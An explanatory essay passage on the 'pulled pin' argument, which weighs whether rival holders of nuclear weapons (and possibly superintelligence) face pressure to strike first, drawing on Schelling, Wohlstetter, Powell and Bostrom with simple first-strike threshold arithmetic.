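# The "pulled pin" argument: whether several independent holders of a destructive technology are under pressure to use it

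## What is the "pulled pin" argument, and where does it come from?

The "pulled pin" argument is that when two or more rivals can each use a destructive technology without the others' consent, each has a reason to use it first, and so somebody will. Nuclear weapons are the main case, because no other technology of this kind has been held by rivals for decades. The argument may also apply to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

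The name refers to a hand grenade, which has a pin that locks its lever in place. Once a soldier pulls the pin, only their grip holds the lever down, and if the grip slackens, the grenade explodes a few seconds later. In the analogy, two enemies stand in a closed room, each gripping a grenade with the pin out. They are safe as long as both keep gripping, but hands tire, and either enemy may decide that throwing now is better than waiting for the other to throw. The analogy fits the tiring better than the throwing, because a grenade in a closed room would probably kill the thrower too, and much of the argument's force depends on a weapon that spares whoever uses it first. "Pulled pin" is not a standard term, but the idea is older than the atomic bomb.

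### Terms

The argument depends more on who can decide to use the technology than on how many weapons exist. A holder is a state or other party with its own centre of control, which is a person or body that can order the technology's use without anyone else's consent. The United States is one holder, however many warheads it owns. In *Loose cannons*, the former nuclear launch officer Bruce Blair (2020) calls the president's authority to order their use "unfettered".

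A first strike is an attack meant to destroy or disarm a rival before it has used its own weapon. It is usually a counterforce attack, which targets the rival's weapons and command systems rather than its cities. A pre-emptive strike is a first strike by a side that believes its rival is about to attack. A preventive strike is an attack by a side that expects its rival to be stronger later, whether or not the rival plans to attack. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann used preventive reasoning when they called for action against the Soviet Union early in the Cold War.

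Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than the attack would benefit it. The threat deters little if a first strike would destroy the means of carrying it out, so deterrence between nuclear states depends on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with unacceptable damage after absorbing a first strike. First-strike advantage is how much less a side loses by striking first than by letting its rival strike first. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first, even in a severe crisis. Commanders whose weapons are exposed face use-or-lose pressure, the incentive to fire weapons that an enemy may otherwise destroy.

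The economist Thomas Schelling took 1914 as the model of an unstable crisis. In a passage from *Arms and Influence* (1966), reproduced in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026), he describes how railways and army reserves made mobilisation hard and dangerous to stop once it had begun, because the steps that prepared a country for war were also the steps that launched one. For Schelling, the worst confrontation is one in which each side thinks it can win by moving first and will lose by being slow. A government in that position also has a commitment problem, meaning that it cannot bind itself to a promise it will later have reason to break. It can promise that its trains are running only for defence, but other countries cannot verify this by watching the trains, which would look the same if it were planning to attack.

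### The five premises

Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. Two or more holders can each act alone.
2. Use of the technology can destroy or disarm the other holder.
3. Acting first is better than letting the other act first.
4. No holder can bind itself to restraint or verify the other's.
5. The situation lasts, so small yearly risks add up.

Premise 3 only compares going first with going second. A holder may prefer going first to going second and still prefer peace to both. Two such holders would leave each other alone if each could be sure of the other, but under premise 4 they can't be. Holder A cannot see B's plans, B cannot prove its good intentions, and A knows that B has the same doubts about A. So A has to worry that B will attack purely out of fear of A, and B has the same worry about A. Whether this makes striking the better choice depends on the size of the first-strike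 advantage and on how likely each side thinks the other is to attack. Game theorists use models of the first strike to try to work this out.

Rethink Priorities points out in *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* that leaders are more likely to strike first if they think their own weapons or their enemy's are vulnerable, even if they are wrong.

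The usual replies to the argument address different premises. Deterrence theorists deny premise 3, because striking first is no escape if the victim can still retaliate. Effective defences on both sides would make premise 2 false. Inspection treaties weaken premise 4. A world government would make premise 1 false, though this would have drawbacks.

### The strong and the weak conclusion

People draw two different conclusions from these premises. The strong conclusion is that some holder will use the technology early, within the first years of rival control or at the first serious crisis. The weak conclusion is that some holder will use it eventually.

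The strong conclusion depends on premises 1 to 4 and on leaders acting in their own interests. The weak conclusion requires less, though it still requires premise 5. It can hold even if premise 3 is false and nobody gains by going first, because false alarms, unauthorised launches and a single reckless leader all count towards it.

Premise 5 rests on simple arithmetic. If the chance of use is *p* in every year, the chance of at least one use in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 percent, that chance is 39 percent over fifty years and 63 percent over a century. If *p* is 0.1 percent, it is just under 10 percent over a century. In both cases, it approaches 100 percent as the number of years increases.

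But use becomes nearly certain only if the yearly risk stays above some minimum. Suppose the risk starts at 1 percent and shrinks by a twentieth each year, as rivals learn to manage each other. Then the total risk over all future time is only about 18 percent. So anyone who asserts the weak conclusion is claiming that rivals cannot keep driving the risk down, and has to defend that claim with evidence about accidents, leaders and crises.

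Nuclear history counts heavily against the strong conclusion, at least for nuclear weapons with the properties they have actually had, but hardly at all against the weak one. Rival control began in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since. A run of 77 such years had about 3 chances in 10,000 of happening at a yearly risk of 10 percent, about 2 in 100 at 5 percent, and 46 in 100 at 1 percent. The weak conclusion needs only a persistent yearly risk of 1 percent or less. Hiroshima and Nagasaki don't support the strong conclusion, because the United States was the only holder in August 1945, so premise 1 was false and there was no rival bomb to pre-empt.

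### Earlier statements of the idea

The argument appeared in print before the atomic bomb existed. The May 1941 issue of the pulp magazine *Astounding Science-Fiction* carried a story called "Solution Unsatisfactory" under the name Anson MacDonald. Panshin, in *The Abyss of Wonder*, identifies MacDonald as Robert Heinlein and dates the writing to December 1940, a year before Pearl Harbor.

In the story, American scientists give up on a uranium explosive and instead make a radioactive dust that kills everyone in a city. No one can find a defence against it. Colonel Manning, who runs the project, tells an aide that once the secret is out, the world will be like a room full of men, each with a loaded .45, who cannot leave and who stay alive only by one another's good will. "All offense and no defense," he adds. The secret cannot be kept. Manning's experts reckon that after the dust is first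 used, any modern radiation laboratory could work out the process in six weeks and make enough for major destruction in another six. The United States must therefore use the dust first and keep the upper hand because, as the narrator explains, "there could not be coequals in the possession of this weapon."

The story contains all five premises, and its plot depends on premise 4. After the dusting of Berlin ends the war in Europe, Washington orders every country to disarm and to hand over its long-range aircraft within a week. The Eurasian Union agrees to everything, then sends bombers carrying its own dust, killing more than 800,000 people in Manhattan. The narrator concedes that the American deadline had pushed the Union into attacking before it was ready, a nearly pure case of use-or-lose pressure. The United States wins partly because a navigation error sends one of its planes to the city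 with the enemy's only dust plant. Manning becomes military dictator of the world, a result that neither he nor the narrator likes.

Heinlein's case is weakest at premise 3. When Manning describes the war to come, the enemy dusts New York and Washington, the surviving American planes poison the enemy's cities in return, and the exchange goes on until roughly three-quarters of humanity is dead. Manning expects the means of retaliation to survive a first strike, yet no one in the cabinet asks whether the prospect of retaliation might deter both sides. He does grant that joining such a war would be "silly and suicidal", but adds that it takes no brains, only a small group hungry for power with some planes and some dust. That is a fair argument for the weak conclusion, but Manning uses it to justify acting at once. The United States and the Soviet Union were later nearly coequals for about a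 quarter of a century.

After 1945 the reasoning moved into public debate. The entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, identifies Russell's 1945 address to the House of Lords on the atomic bomb as an early version. In "The Future of Mankind", from *Unpopular essays* (Russell, 1950), Russell forecast that, unless something quite unforeseeable occurred, one of three things would happen by the end of the twentieth century: human life would end, humanity would revert to barbarism, or a single world government would hold a monopoly of the major weapons. The Japan Times (2016) notes that he saw world government as the only alternative to the other two. None of the three had happened by 2000, or by the time UnHerd (2021) revisited the prediction.

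Russell's forecast is the weak conclusion with a deadline. It depends on premise 1, since the way out is a monopoly, and on premise 5, but it doesn't require an advantage for the side that moves first. The forecast failed because of its deadline. For catastrophe to be 90 percent likely within fifty years, the yearly risk would have to be about 4.5 percent. A yearly risk of half a percent would still be dreadful, but it gives only a 22 percent chance over the same period, so one can share Russell's alarm and still think the forecast claimed far too much.

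The best-known image comes from the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*, Oppenheimer (1953) likened the two great powers to "two scorpions in a bottle", each able to kill the other, but only by risking its own life. The image includes premises 1 and 2 but not premise 3, because the scorpion that stings first may well die too, whereas Heinlein's gunman may walk away after a quick shot. It therefore describes deterrence at least as much as the pulled pin, though Oppenheimer wrote of a risk of death, not a certainty, and a frightened power might think the risk worth taking.

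Oppenheimer worried most about time. He guessed that the Soviet Union was roughly four years behind, and he thought the lead would soon count for little, because America's twenty-thousandth bomb would not, in any deep strategic sense, offset the Soviet Union's two-thousandth. He saw the "atomic clock" ticking faster, while any easing of the political quarrel was much further away. This is premise 5, that the danger grows from year to year. Part of his remedy bears on premise 4. He wanted Washington to publish rough figures for its atomic armaments, because he thought peace was safer if the enemy knew the basic facts. He took seriously the objection that publicity might make Americans too ready to accept preventive war, but thought a country that had not faced the danger was more likely to stumble into it.

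Oppenheimer's essay cites as an example of folly an air-defence officer's remark that American policy was to protect the striking force and not really the country. The example reads oddly now because later strategists built much of deterrence theory on protecting the striking force, so that it could survive a first strike and retaliate. By Oppenheimer's account, American planners in 1953 were instead committed, rather rigidly, to a massive initial assault.

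The fullest modern version is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, and people and governments have a wide range of motives, with a few willing to destroy everything no matter what happens to them. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a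 fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

The pulled pin matches one branch of the hypothesis, which Bostrom calls Type-2a or "safe first strike". In this branch, the technology has a few ordinary holders whose incentives push them towards mass destruction. This differs from the "easy nukes" branch, where anyone can build a bomb at home and the danger comes from the rare person who wants to. Bostrom illustrates a safe first strike by imagining a Cold War in which navies could easily track missile submarines, one nuclear explosion destroyed other warheads over a much wider radius, and nobody could detect a missile launch in time to respond. Neither superpower could then have counted on being able to retaliate. Whichever struck first would have come through relatively unscathed, or believed that it would, and mutual fear could easily have set off a rush to all-out war.

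Bostrom reaches this strong conclusion by stipulating premise 3. Premises 1 and 2 follow from the existence of the arsenals, and premise 4 from the lack of any reliable way to solve global coordination problems. He does not say that the real Cold War met these conditions. He reports that nuclear strategists widely believe that both superpowers had a reasonably secure second strike by the mid-1960s, and that American war plans had leaned much more towards pre-emption before then. According to a shorter version of the idea in Aeon, the superpowers had some incentives to strike, though not strong ones. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the urn holds a black ball at all, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it does not.

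Bostrom also extends Type-2a to cases in which nobody attacks anyone. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom imagines that the calculations had instead left a 1 percent chance of ending all life, and that settling the question would have taken another ten years. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would have wanted everyone to wait, but they might have gone ahead with the test because they feared that Hitler would not wait.

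## When is it rational to strike first, and does the ability to retaliate remove the reason?

A few lines of arithmetic show how much fear it takes to make a given first-strike advantage worth acting on.

### The simplest model

Take a holder deciding, in the middle of a crisis, whether to strike or wait. If neither side strikes, the cost is zero. Striking first costs *F*, which includes whatever retaliation the rival can still manage. Suffering a first strike costs *S*. The holder believes that the rival will strike with probability *q*. Waiting then has an expected cost of *q* × *S*, while striking costs *F* for certain, so striking is the cheaper choice when

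*qS* > *F*, or *q* > *F*/*S*.

Suppose *S* is 100. If *F* is 20, the threshold is 0.2, so the holder does better to strike if it thinks the chance of attack is above 20%. If *F* is 95, the threshold is 0.95, so the holder does better to wait unless it is almost certain of an attack. Premise 3 is true in both cases, because going first beats going second by 80 points when *F* is 20 and by 5 when *F* is 95. But the holder must be much surer of an attack before a 5-point advantage justifies striking. If *F* equals *S*, striking is never better than waiting, even if an attack is certain.

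The model assumes that a holder loses nothing by waiting if no attack comes. A leader who is about to lose an ally or a conventional war may expect a loss even then. If that loss is *P*, the threshold for striking first falls to (*F* − *P*)/(*S* − *P*). With *F* and *P* both at 20, the threshold is zero, and the slightest suspicion justifies a strike. With *F* at 95, the same *P* only lowers it from 0.95 to about 0.94. Desperation therefore makes a large difference only when the holder would lose relatively little by striking first. A holder that expects to be weaker next year also loses by waiting, which is the reasoning behind preventive war.

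### Fear of the other side's fear

*q* is the hard part to estimate because it is a belief about a rival who is forming the same kind of belief. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could reason their way into a war that neither wanted. The version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) opens with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and the other may be about to shoot for the same reason.

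Schelling first tried to model each side's fear of attack as an endless chain of probabilities (the chance that the other side wants to attack, the chance that it thinks we want to, and so on). He gave up on that because each probability was a separate guess, unconnected to the others. So he built a game. Peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack is worth 0.5, suffering one is worth −0.5, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. Each player also has a known chance of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or by mistake. If that chance is 0.2 for both, mutual waiting is worth 0.64 to each and attacking a rival who means to wait is worth only 0.4, so both wait. If it is 0.8 for both, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack, and the switch from waiting to attacking comes at 0.5.

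In this game the players' fears do not compound, although Schelling expected them to. Below the tipping point, fear adds nothing to the original danger. A player who can see that a 20 percent chance of irrational attack will not provoke the rival has no reason to fear a pre-emptive strike, and so no reason to launch one. Above the tipping point, attack is certain even if only one player is dangerous, because the other must strike in self-defence and the dangerous player, knowing this, strikes too.

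That result depends on both players knowing the odds and calculating calmly. If the householder is merely nervous, the burglar sees it and gets nervous too, and each becomes more likely to fire. Schelling found that rational governments can behave in much the same way if their warning systems are imperfect. A frightened government accepts weaker evidence that the shapes on its radar are bombers rather than seagulls. This makes it less likely to miss a real attack, but more likely to retaliate by mistake against a rival that has done nothing. The rival notices the extra danger and starts accepting weaker evidence too.

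As a rough illustration, suppose each side's chance of launching in a crisis is 3 percent plus half of the other side's chance. One side's 3 percent raises the other's chance to 4.5 percent, which raises the first side's to 5.25 percent, and both eventually settle at 6 percent. If each side adds nine-tenths of the other's chance instead of half, both settle at 30 percent. If each adds all of the other's chance, both rise to certainty. Schelling's condition for stability similarly requires that the strength of one side's reaction multiplied by the strength of the other's be less than one.

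So the spiral does not have to end in attack, but it does if the reactions are too strong or if it settles above *F*/*S*. A 30 percent fear of attack justifies striking when that threshold is 0.2 but not when it is 0.95.

Schelling concluded from this that if both sides are equally likely to attack on purpose, and victory is worth no more than peace, both could be better off with no warning systems than with the oversensitive ones they would choose separately. Such a bargain would be hard to enforce, because an inspector can look at a radar station but not at the standard of evidence its commander will apply in an emergency. The richer side might therefore, he concluded, benefit from paying for better radar for its enemy.

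It is less clear that this kind of fear has started many real wars. The historian Francis Gavin thinks it has not. His *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026) argues that Schelling and his colleagues relied on simplified versions of Pearl Harbor and of July 1914, the crisis behind Schelling's picture of runaway mobilisation. Most historians now explain the First World War more by deliberate political decisions than by railway timetables. Before Pearl Harbor, Washington had made demands of Japan that both governments understood would make war very likely. Gavin's argument is a good one against the view that weapons alone can push two contented states into war, but it is weaker against the claim that vulnerable weapons make an existing quarrel more dangerous. Also, few of the wars historians can study involved weapons that could disarm a great power within hours.

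### The option of backing down

The householder and the burglar can shoot or wait, but governments in a crisis can also back down. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, the political scientist Robert Powell (1989) treats a crisis as a sequence of choices and describes games in which striking first has an advantage but nobody ever does it. He identifies four general conditions that together guarantee this, and concludes that strategists had paid too much attention to first-strike advantage, which is only one of several interacting causes of instability.

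In the simple model, the option to back down helps prevent a first strike only when retaliation would make striking worse than the humiliation of backing down. Suppose that backing down means a loss of 30 and reliably ends the crisis. If *F* is 95, a frightened holder backs down once *q* passes 0.3. It never strikes, however frightened it is, because striking would mean a larger loss. Its rival can work this out, and so has less reason to fear a pre-emptive strike and less reason to launch one. If *F* is 20, striking means a smaller loss than backing down, so the option doesn't help.

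*Stability and the lack of control*, a chapter of Powell's book on deterrence (2009), extends the result to more than two nuclear powers. With *M* powers, a crisis is completely stable if the belief in war needed to justify a first strike is higher than (*M* − 1)/*M*, which is two-thirds for three powers and eight-ninths for nine. Roughly, the fraction arises because only one power can go first, so they cannot all be nearly certain that another will. If *F*/*S* is treated as the belief needed to justify a strike, a value of 0.95 meets this condition even with nine powers, while 0.2 does not meet it with two.

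However, a concession is worth making only if it stops the attack, and it cannot stop a missile launched by mistake. It may also leave the conceding side weaker in the next crisis. The commitment problem then returns, because the side that gained the concession cannot commit to not demanding more.

### Which game is it?

Game theorists have three standard games for situations like this. In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately, and each does better by accusing the other, whether or not the other accuses him. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if both stay at their posts, but either will leave to chase a hare if he doubts that the other will stay. In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face, but a collision is the worst result for both.

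| Game | Best move if the rival holds back | Best move if the rival attacks or stands firm | Effect of fearing the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Attack | Attack | None, since each attacks anyway |
| Stag hunt | Hold back | Attack | Makes attack more tempting |
| Chicken | Press on | Give way | Makes giving way more tempting |

The five premises establish only that the holders are in a stag hunt. With *S* at 100, *F* at 20 and peace at zero, peace is the best outcome for both sides, as it is in Schelling's original payoffs. People who draw the strong conclusion tend to talk as if the holders were in a prisoner's dilemma, where attacking is better whatever the other side does.

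The stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma only under a further assumption. A holder might value victory more than peace. If a monopoly of the weapon is worth 30, for example, a strike that loses 20 yields a net gain of 10. Or each side might already think the other very likely to attack for no good reason, as in Schelling's game when the chance of irrational attack is 0.8 on both sides. Either assumption could be true, but anyone who asserts the strong conclusion has to show that one of them is.

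Deterrence theorists see a nuclear crisis as closer to the game of Chicken. When both sides can retaliate, each chooses between pressing on and giving way, and fear makes both more careful. Whether fear is dangerous or useful therefore depends on whether the weapons can survive an attack.

### Deterrence theory's answer

Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, argues in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that deterring an attack requires being able to strike back after suffering it, and that owning bombs does not guarantee this. He was disputing a common view of the 1950s, held by Winston Churchill and the physicist Patrick Blackett among others, that two nuclear powers would automatically deter each other. People who held this view often cited Oppenheimer's comparison of the two powers to scorpions in a bottle.

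Wohlstetter criticized the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads with a missile for each, and America had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, it would be folly for the Russians to attack. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere was assuming the ten bombs would reach their targets. If the bombers stood at ten separate bases in extremely strong shelters, the chance of any one surviving the attack aimed at it would be about one in a million. Few American bombers were safely in the air, either. Official figures for 1956 showed them flying 31 hours a month, about 4 percent of the time, and some of those flights carried no bombs.

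Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force must clear. It has to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the air defences and destroy its targets. If four-fifths of the remaining force cleared each of the last five hurdles, only about a third of the original force would complete the mission. Different weapons are weak at different hurdles; a missile submarine, for example, is good at surviving an attack, but its crew may never receive the order to retaliate. Shelters make the targets harder to destroy. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people in an unsheltered city of 900,000, but that it would take about 60 if the inhabitants had strong shelters.

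He also argued that nuclear war need not look like suicide to the side that starts it. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered. If its leaders expected to keep losses well below that, and the alternative was defeat in a smaller war, revolt in Eastern Europe or an American attack, striking first could be the smaller risk. In terms of the simple model, he was warning that *F* could be lower than Westerners supposed and that *P* could be high. But he thought deterrence was feasible in the 1960s if governments worked hard at it.

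Most of the work was protecting weapons. Schelling wrote that the balance is stable only when neither side, by striking first, can destroy the other's ability to strike back. He compared an unstable balance to an Old West gunfight in which either man can kill the other and the quicker one lives. If both were sure of living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would gain by drawing first. By this reasoning, 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a one-in-ten chance of surviving.

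This contradicts some common moral intuitions. In Schelling's sense, a missile that can hit only cities is defensive, because it cannot disarm anyone and gives its owner no reason to strike first, while an accurate missile that threatens only other missiles is provocative. Schelling also doubted that the United States should want to be the only country with invulnerable missile submarines, because if it had no intention of striking first, it would usually benefit from the Soviet Union knowing that Soviet weapons were safe.

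If both sides have a secure second strike, each can destroy the other's society even after absorbing an all-out counterforce attack. This condition is called mutual assured destruction, and the political scientist Stephen Van Evera makes the case for its benefits in *Weapons of Mass Destruction and World Politics*, lecture notes for a course at MIT. He argues that nuclear weapons are so cheap, light and easy to hide that protecting them costs far less than destroying them. Past a certain point, extra weapons no longer change how much damage either side can do. Striking first to improve the ratio of forces then gains a country nothing that matters, which removes the first-strike advantage and the pressure for pre-emptive war. Neither superpower wanted mutual assured destruction, and each tried to deny the other a second strike, but in Van Evera's view they failed because of the technology.

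Van Evera makes the case conditional on six assumptions about whoever holds the weapons. They must:

- have a territory against which others can retaliate
- care about casualties
- not value conquest too highly
- see their rivals' strength and likely reactions fairly accurately
- be unable to use or pass on the weapons anonymously
- have enough industry to build large, secure arsenals

Without these, the threat of destruction can encourage a first strike instead of deterring it. If a neighbour seems certain to attack eventually and kill hundreds of millions, striking first can look sensible even if the retaliation kills tens of millions. In the simple model, this is the case where *F*/*S* is around a tenth and *q* is close to 1. Biological weapons fit the assumptions badly because an attacker can use them anonymously, although an infectious agent may also spread back to the attacker's own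 people. Van Evera lists a world of mutual first-strike capabilities as an alternative to mutual assured destruction. He calls it WORSE because "winning only requires striking early", which is the same pressure that the pulled pin argument describes.

### Why the size of the arsenal matters

Suppose a surprise attack destroys 95 percent of the victim's warheads. A country that started with 1,500 has 75 left, enough to wreck any country, while a country that started with 20 has one. An attack would have to destroy more than 99.9 percent of the 1,500 to leave only one.

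Average numbers of surviving warheads understate the difference between the two arsenals. If each warhead had an independent 5 percent chance of surviving, the chance that none survived would be about 36 percent with 20 warheads and practically zero with 1,500. In practice, their chances of survival are linked, because one submarine or missile may carry several warheads, and an attack that destroys the command system could prevent hundreds from being launched. The number of separate targets and of separate ways to send the launch order is therefore a better guide to safety than the number of warheads.

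Schelling made the same point from the attacker's side. He supposed that 100 surviving missiles would be enough to deter, and that each attacking missile had an even chance of destroying one on the ground. To leave fewer than 100 survivors, the attacker would need a little over 200 missiles against a force of 200, more than 800 against 400, and more than 2,400 against 800. The more missiles both sides have, the harder it is for either to gain a decisive lead by cheating or by building faster. Schelling therefore argued for judging disarmament plans one by one, since a treaty that cut both arsenals to a few dozen exposed missiles could make a first strike more attractive. His calculation assumes one warhead per missile. Putting several warheads on each missile helps the attacker, because one attacking missile can then threaten several on the ground.

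The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought numbers mattered less. He argued that nuclear rivalry is stable because the possible losses are so large and obvious that even ambitious leaders become cautious. In his view, a small force can deter as long as the attacker cannot be sure of destroying all of it. An attacker facing those 20 warheads would have a 64 percent chance of leaving at least one, and Waltz would expect that to be enough to deter the attack. He extended the argument to new nuclear states in a debate with Scott Sagan.

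Wohlstetter had already attacked the idea that uncertainty protects the defender. He argued that the attacker picks the day, can study the defences at each hurdle beforehand, and knows how accurate its own missiles are even if the victim does not. He was right on the narrow point that an attacker may be confident about things the defender doesn't know. Waltz's answer looks better when the attacker has little to gain. A government that is content with peace will hardly accept a 64 percent chance of losing a city, but one that expects to lose everything by waiting might. Both men thought a deterrent force had to be able to survive an attack, but they disagreed about how hard that is to arrange.

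### Can better weapons bring back the first strike?

A secure ability to retaliate depends on engineering, which changes over time. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that better accuracy and better sensors are weakening the two main protections of a nuclear arsenal, strong shelters and concealment. Schelling, writing when a long-range missile might miss by two or three miles, reasoned that such an error made little difference to an attack on a city but could save a missile in a concrete shelter. Shelters therefore give less protection as accuracy improves.

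More effective attacks endanger small arsenals first. If an attack destroys 99 percent of warheads instead of 95 percent, the expected number of survivors from an arsenal of 20 falls from 1 to 0.2, but a country with 1,500 could still expect to keep 15. Accuracy does not help against a submarine that the attacker cannot find. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) says that the survival of retaliatory forces depends largely on how hard it is to find mobile missiles and submarines and track them until a weapon arrives. A disarming strike has to find and track nearly all of them at the same time. The defender can add decoys, move its launchers more often or build more of them, though this is easier for a rich country.

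*The Nuclear Seduction* (Schwartz and Derber, 1989) argues that the whole contest has been irrelevant, because neither superpower had a usable nuclear superiority after the Soviet Union acquired a basic arsenal in about 1960. Bostrom reports that strategists usually put the date later, in the mid-1960s. The earlier date is also hard to reconcile with Wohlstetter's fear that America might be unable to deter an attack at certain moments in the 1960s. The dates differ partly because writers disagree about how much damage a country must be able to inflict to deter an attack. If losing a handful of cities is unacceptable, a basic arsenal is enough, but a planner who imagines an enemy prepared to lose millions of people will ask for much more.

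The best evidence for Lieber and Press's worry would be a state acting on it. Fear of a disarming strike can cause trouble even if the strike would fail. A government that thinks its missiles are exposed may keep them ready to fire at short notice, or let more officers launch them. These steps make its retaliation more certain, but they also raise the chance of a mistaken or unauthorised launch, and a rival who sees them will raise its estimate of *q*. Better counterforce therefore does some of its harm through the warning-system spiral that Schelling described, even when *F* has hardly changed.

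### Would anyone retaliate?

A country that has suffered a devastating attack cannot undo it by killing the attacker's population, and retaliating may lead to the loss of whatever it has left. An attacker might bet that the victim will see this and hold back. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, Powell (2003) treats credibility as the fundamental problem of nuclear deterrence. The problem is how a state can believably threaten a punishment that would lead to its own destruction.

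Doubt about whether the victim would retaliate weakens deterrence against an all-out first strike, but less than it might seem, because the attacker bears the risk of guessing wrong. Suppose the attacker loses 20 if the victim does nothing and 95 if the victim retaliates. At an even chance of retaliation, *F* is 57.5 and the threshold for striking is 0.575. At a 90 percent chance, the threshold is 0.875. Even a modest chance of ruin is therefore a substantial deterrent. The victim may also act from anger or on standing orders, so the attacker cannot count on it to weigh the consequences before retaliating.

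The threat is much less believable when the provocation is small. Few people would expect Washington to start a war that would destroy the United States because Soviet troops had closed a road to Berlin. Schelling's solution was the "threat that leaves something to chance". A government that cannot credibly promise to start an all-out war may still be able to start something that might get out of hand. The threat "row, or I'll tip the boat and drown us both" is hard to believe, but rocking the boat is persuasive, because it might tip whether or not anyone means it to. Schelling argued that the danger grows as a crisis deepens, and that either side could fall into war despite every effort not to, and take the other with it.

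Powell modeled this as a contest of resolve, where a state's resolve is the greatest risk of nuclear attack it will run to get its way. If both sides know which is more resolute, the less resolute one backs down at once and there is no crisis. Dangerous crises happen when each side thinks it is probably the more resolute. Neither has to be reckless, because both may hate raising the risk and still prefer raising it further to giving in.

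This restores the credibility of nuclear threats, but the threats work only if the risk is real. Schelling gave the example of imposing a 1 percent chance of disaster for every week that the enemy refuses to comply. The cumulative chance is 12 percent after thirteen weeks and 41 percent after a year. In deterrence theory, a deliberate first strike is irrational, which counters the strong conclusion. But the bargaining that the theory permits supports the weak conclusion, which includes war by accident as well as by choice.

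Gavin finds the two halves of Schelling's work hard to reconcile. In July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, President Kennedy read a memo in which Schelling argued that any use of nuclear weapons should be a matter of nerve and bargaining, with the destruction of targets incidental. At nearly the same time, Schelling was co-writing a book about how to prevent a war that neither superpower wanted. Paul Nitze, then a senior Pentagon official, later objected to the memo's reasoning. He thought that if America used three weapons, the Soviets might use six, America would reply with twelve, and sooner or later one side would stop signaling and take the advantages of a first strike.

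In the simple model, Nitze's objection is that each exchange raises *q* until it passes *F*/*S*. His last step follows only if striking first still brings a worthwhile advantage, which was a serious worry in 1961, before both sides had reasonably secure retaliation. A secure second strike greatly weakens the objection. With *F* at 95, a leader in the middle of such an exchange would have to be almost certain of an all-out attack before it made sense to launch one, and would probably do better to stop. But a secure second strike does not remove the objection, because leaders would have to judge this under fire, with little time and poor information. Schelling himself listed panic, misunderstanding and failed communications among the things that can start a war.

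### The stability-instability paradox

A stable nuclear balance may encourage smaller wars, because each side trusts the other not to escalate. This is called the stability-instability paradox. The usual example is India and Pakistan, which both tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought a war in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) recounts a debate between S. Paul Kapur and Šumit Ganguly over whether the tests helped prompt such conflicts or the conflicts happened despite the tests. One case cannot settle that, since the two countries had already fought over Kashmir before either had nuclear weapons.

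A limited war between nuclear powers could slide down Schelling's slope, because neither side fully controls where it will lead, and this danger deters people from starting one. Some Cold War planners relied on this danger. Trager describes how they talked of "coupling" a conventional war to a global nuclear one, which was a way of asking for a less stable balance without using the word "destabilise". Powell later built a formal model of brinkmanship with a trade-off between power and risk, in which a challenger who uses more military force also runs a greater risk of escalation. In the model, the challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side.

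The reply works only if nuclear stability is incomplete. If leaders are certain that a border war will not turn nuclear, nuclear weapons do nothing to prevent it. If they fear that it might, they have more reason to keep the peace, but any war they do fight could turn nuclear. No arrangement of forces removes both dangers, so a rivalry can be stable in Schelling's sense and still produce crises for decades. Schwartz and Derber argue that the main nuclear danger of the Cold War came from these conflicts, in which leaders who understood what a nuclear war would do were still willing to risk one for political ends.

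## Do states attack to stop a rival from getting the weapon?

Mutual deterrence requires both sides to have the weapon. Until the second side has it, the first can attack without risking nuclear retaliation, and it knows this will not last. If premise 4 is correct and no promise can bind a rival once it is armed, a government might decide to bomb the rival's laboratories and reactors while it still can.

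### Why a rising rival's promises are worth little

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), explains how two governments that understand each other perfectly can still go to war and leave both worse off. Because fighting harms both sides, some division of whatever they are disputing must be better for both than war. But if one side is growing stronger, it can demand a better division later, and no court or police force can hold it to the earlier one. The declining side may then prefer to fight while its odds are still good.

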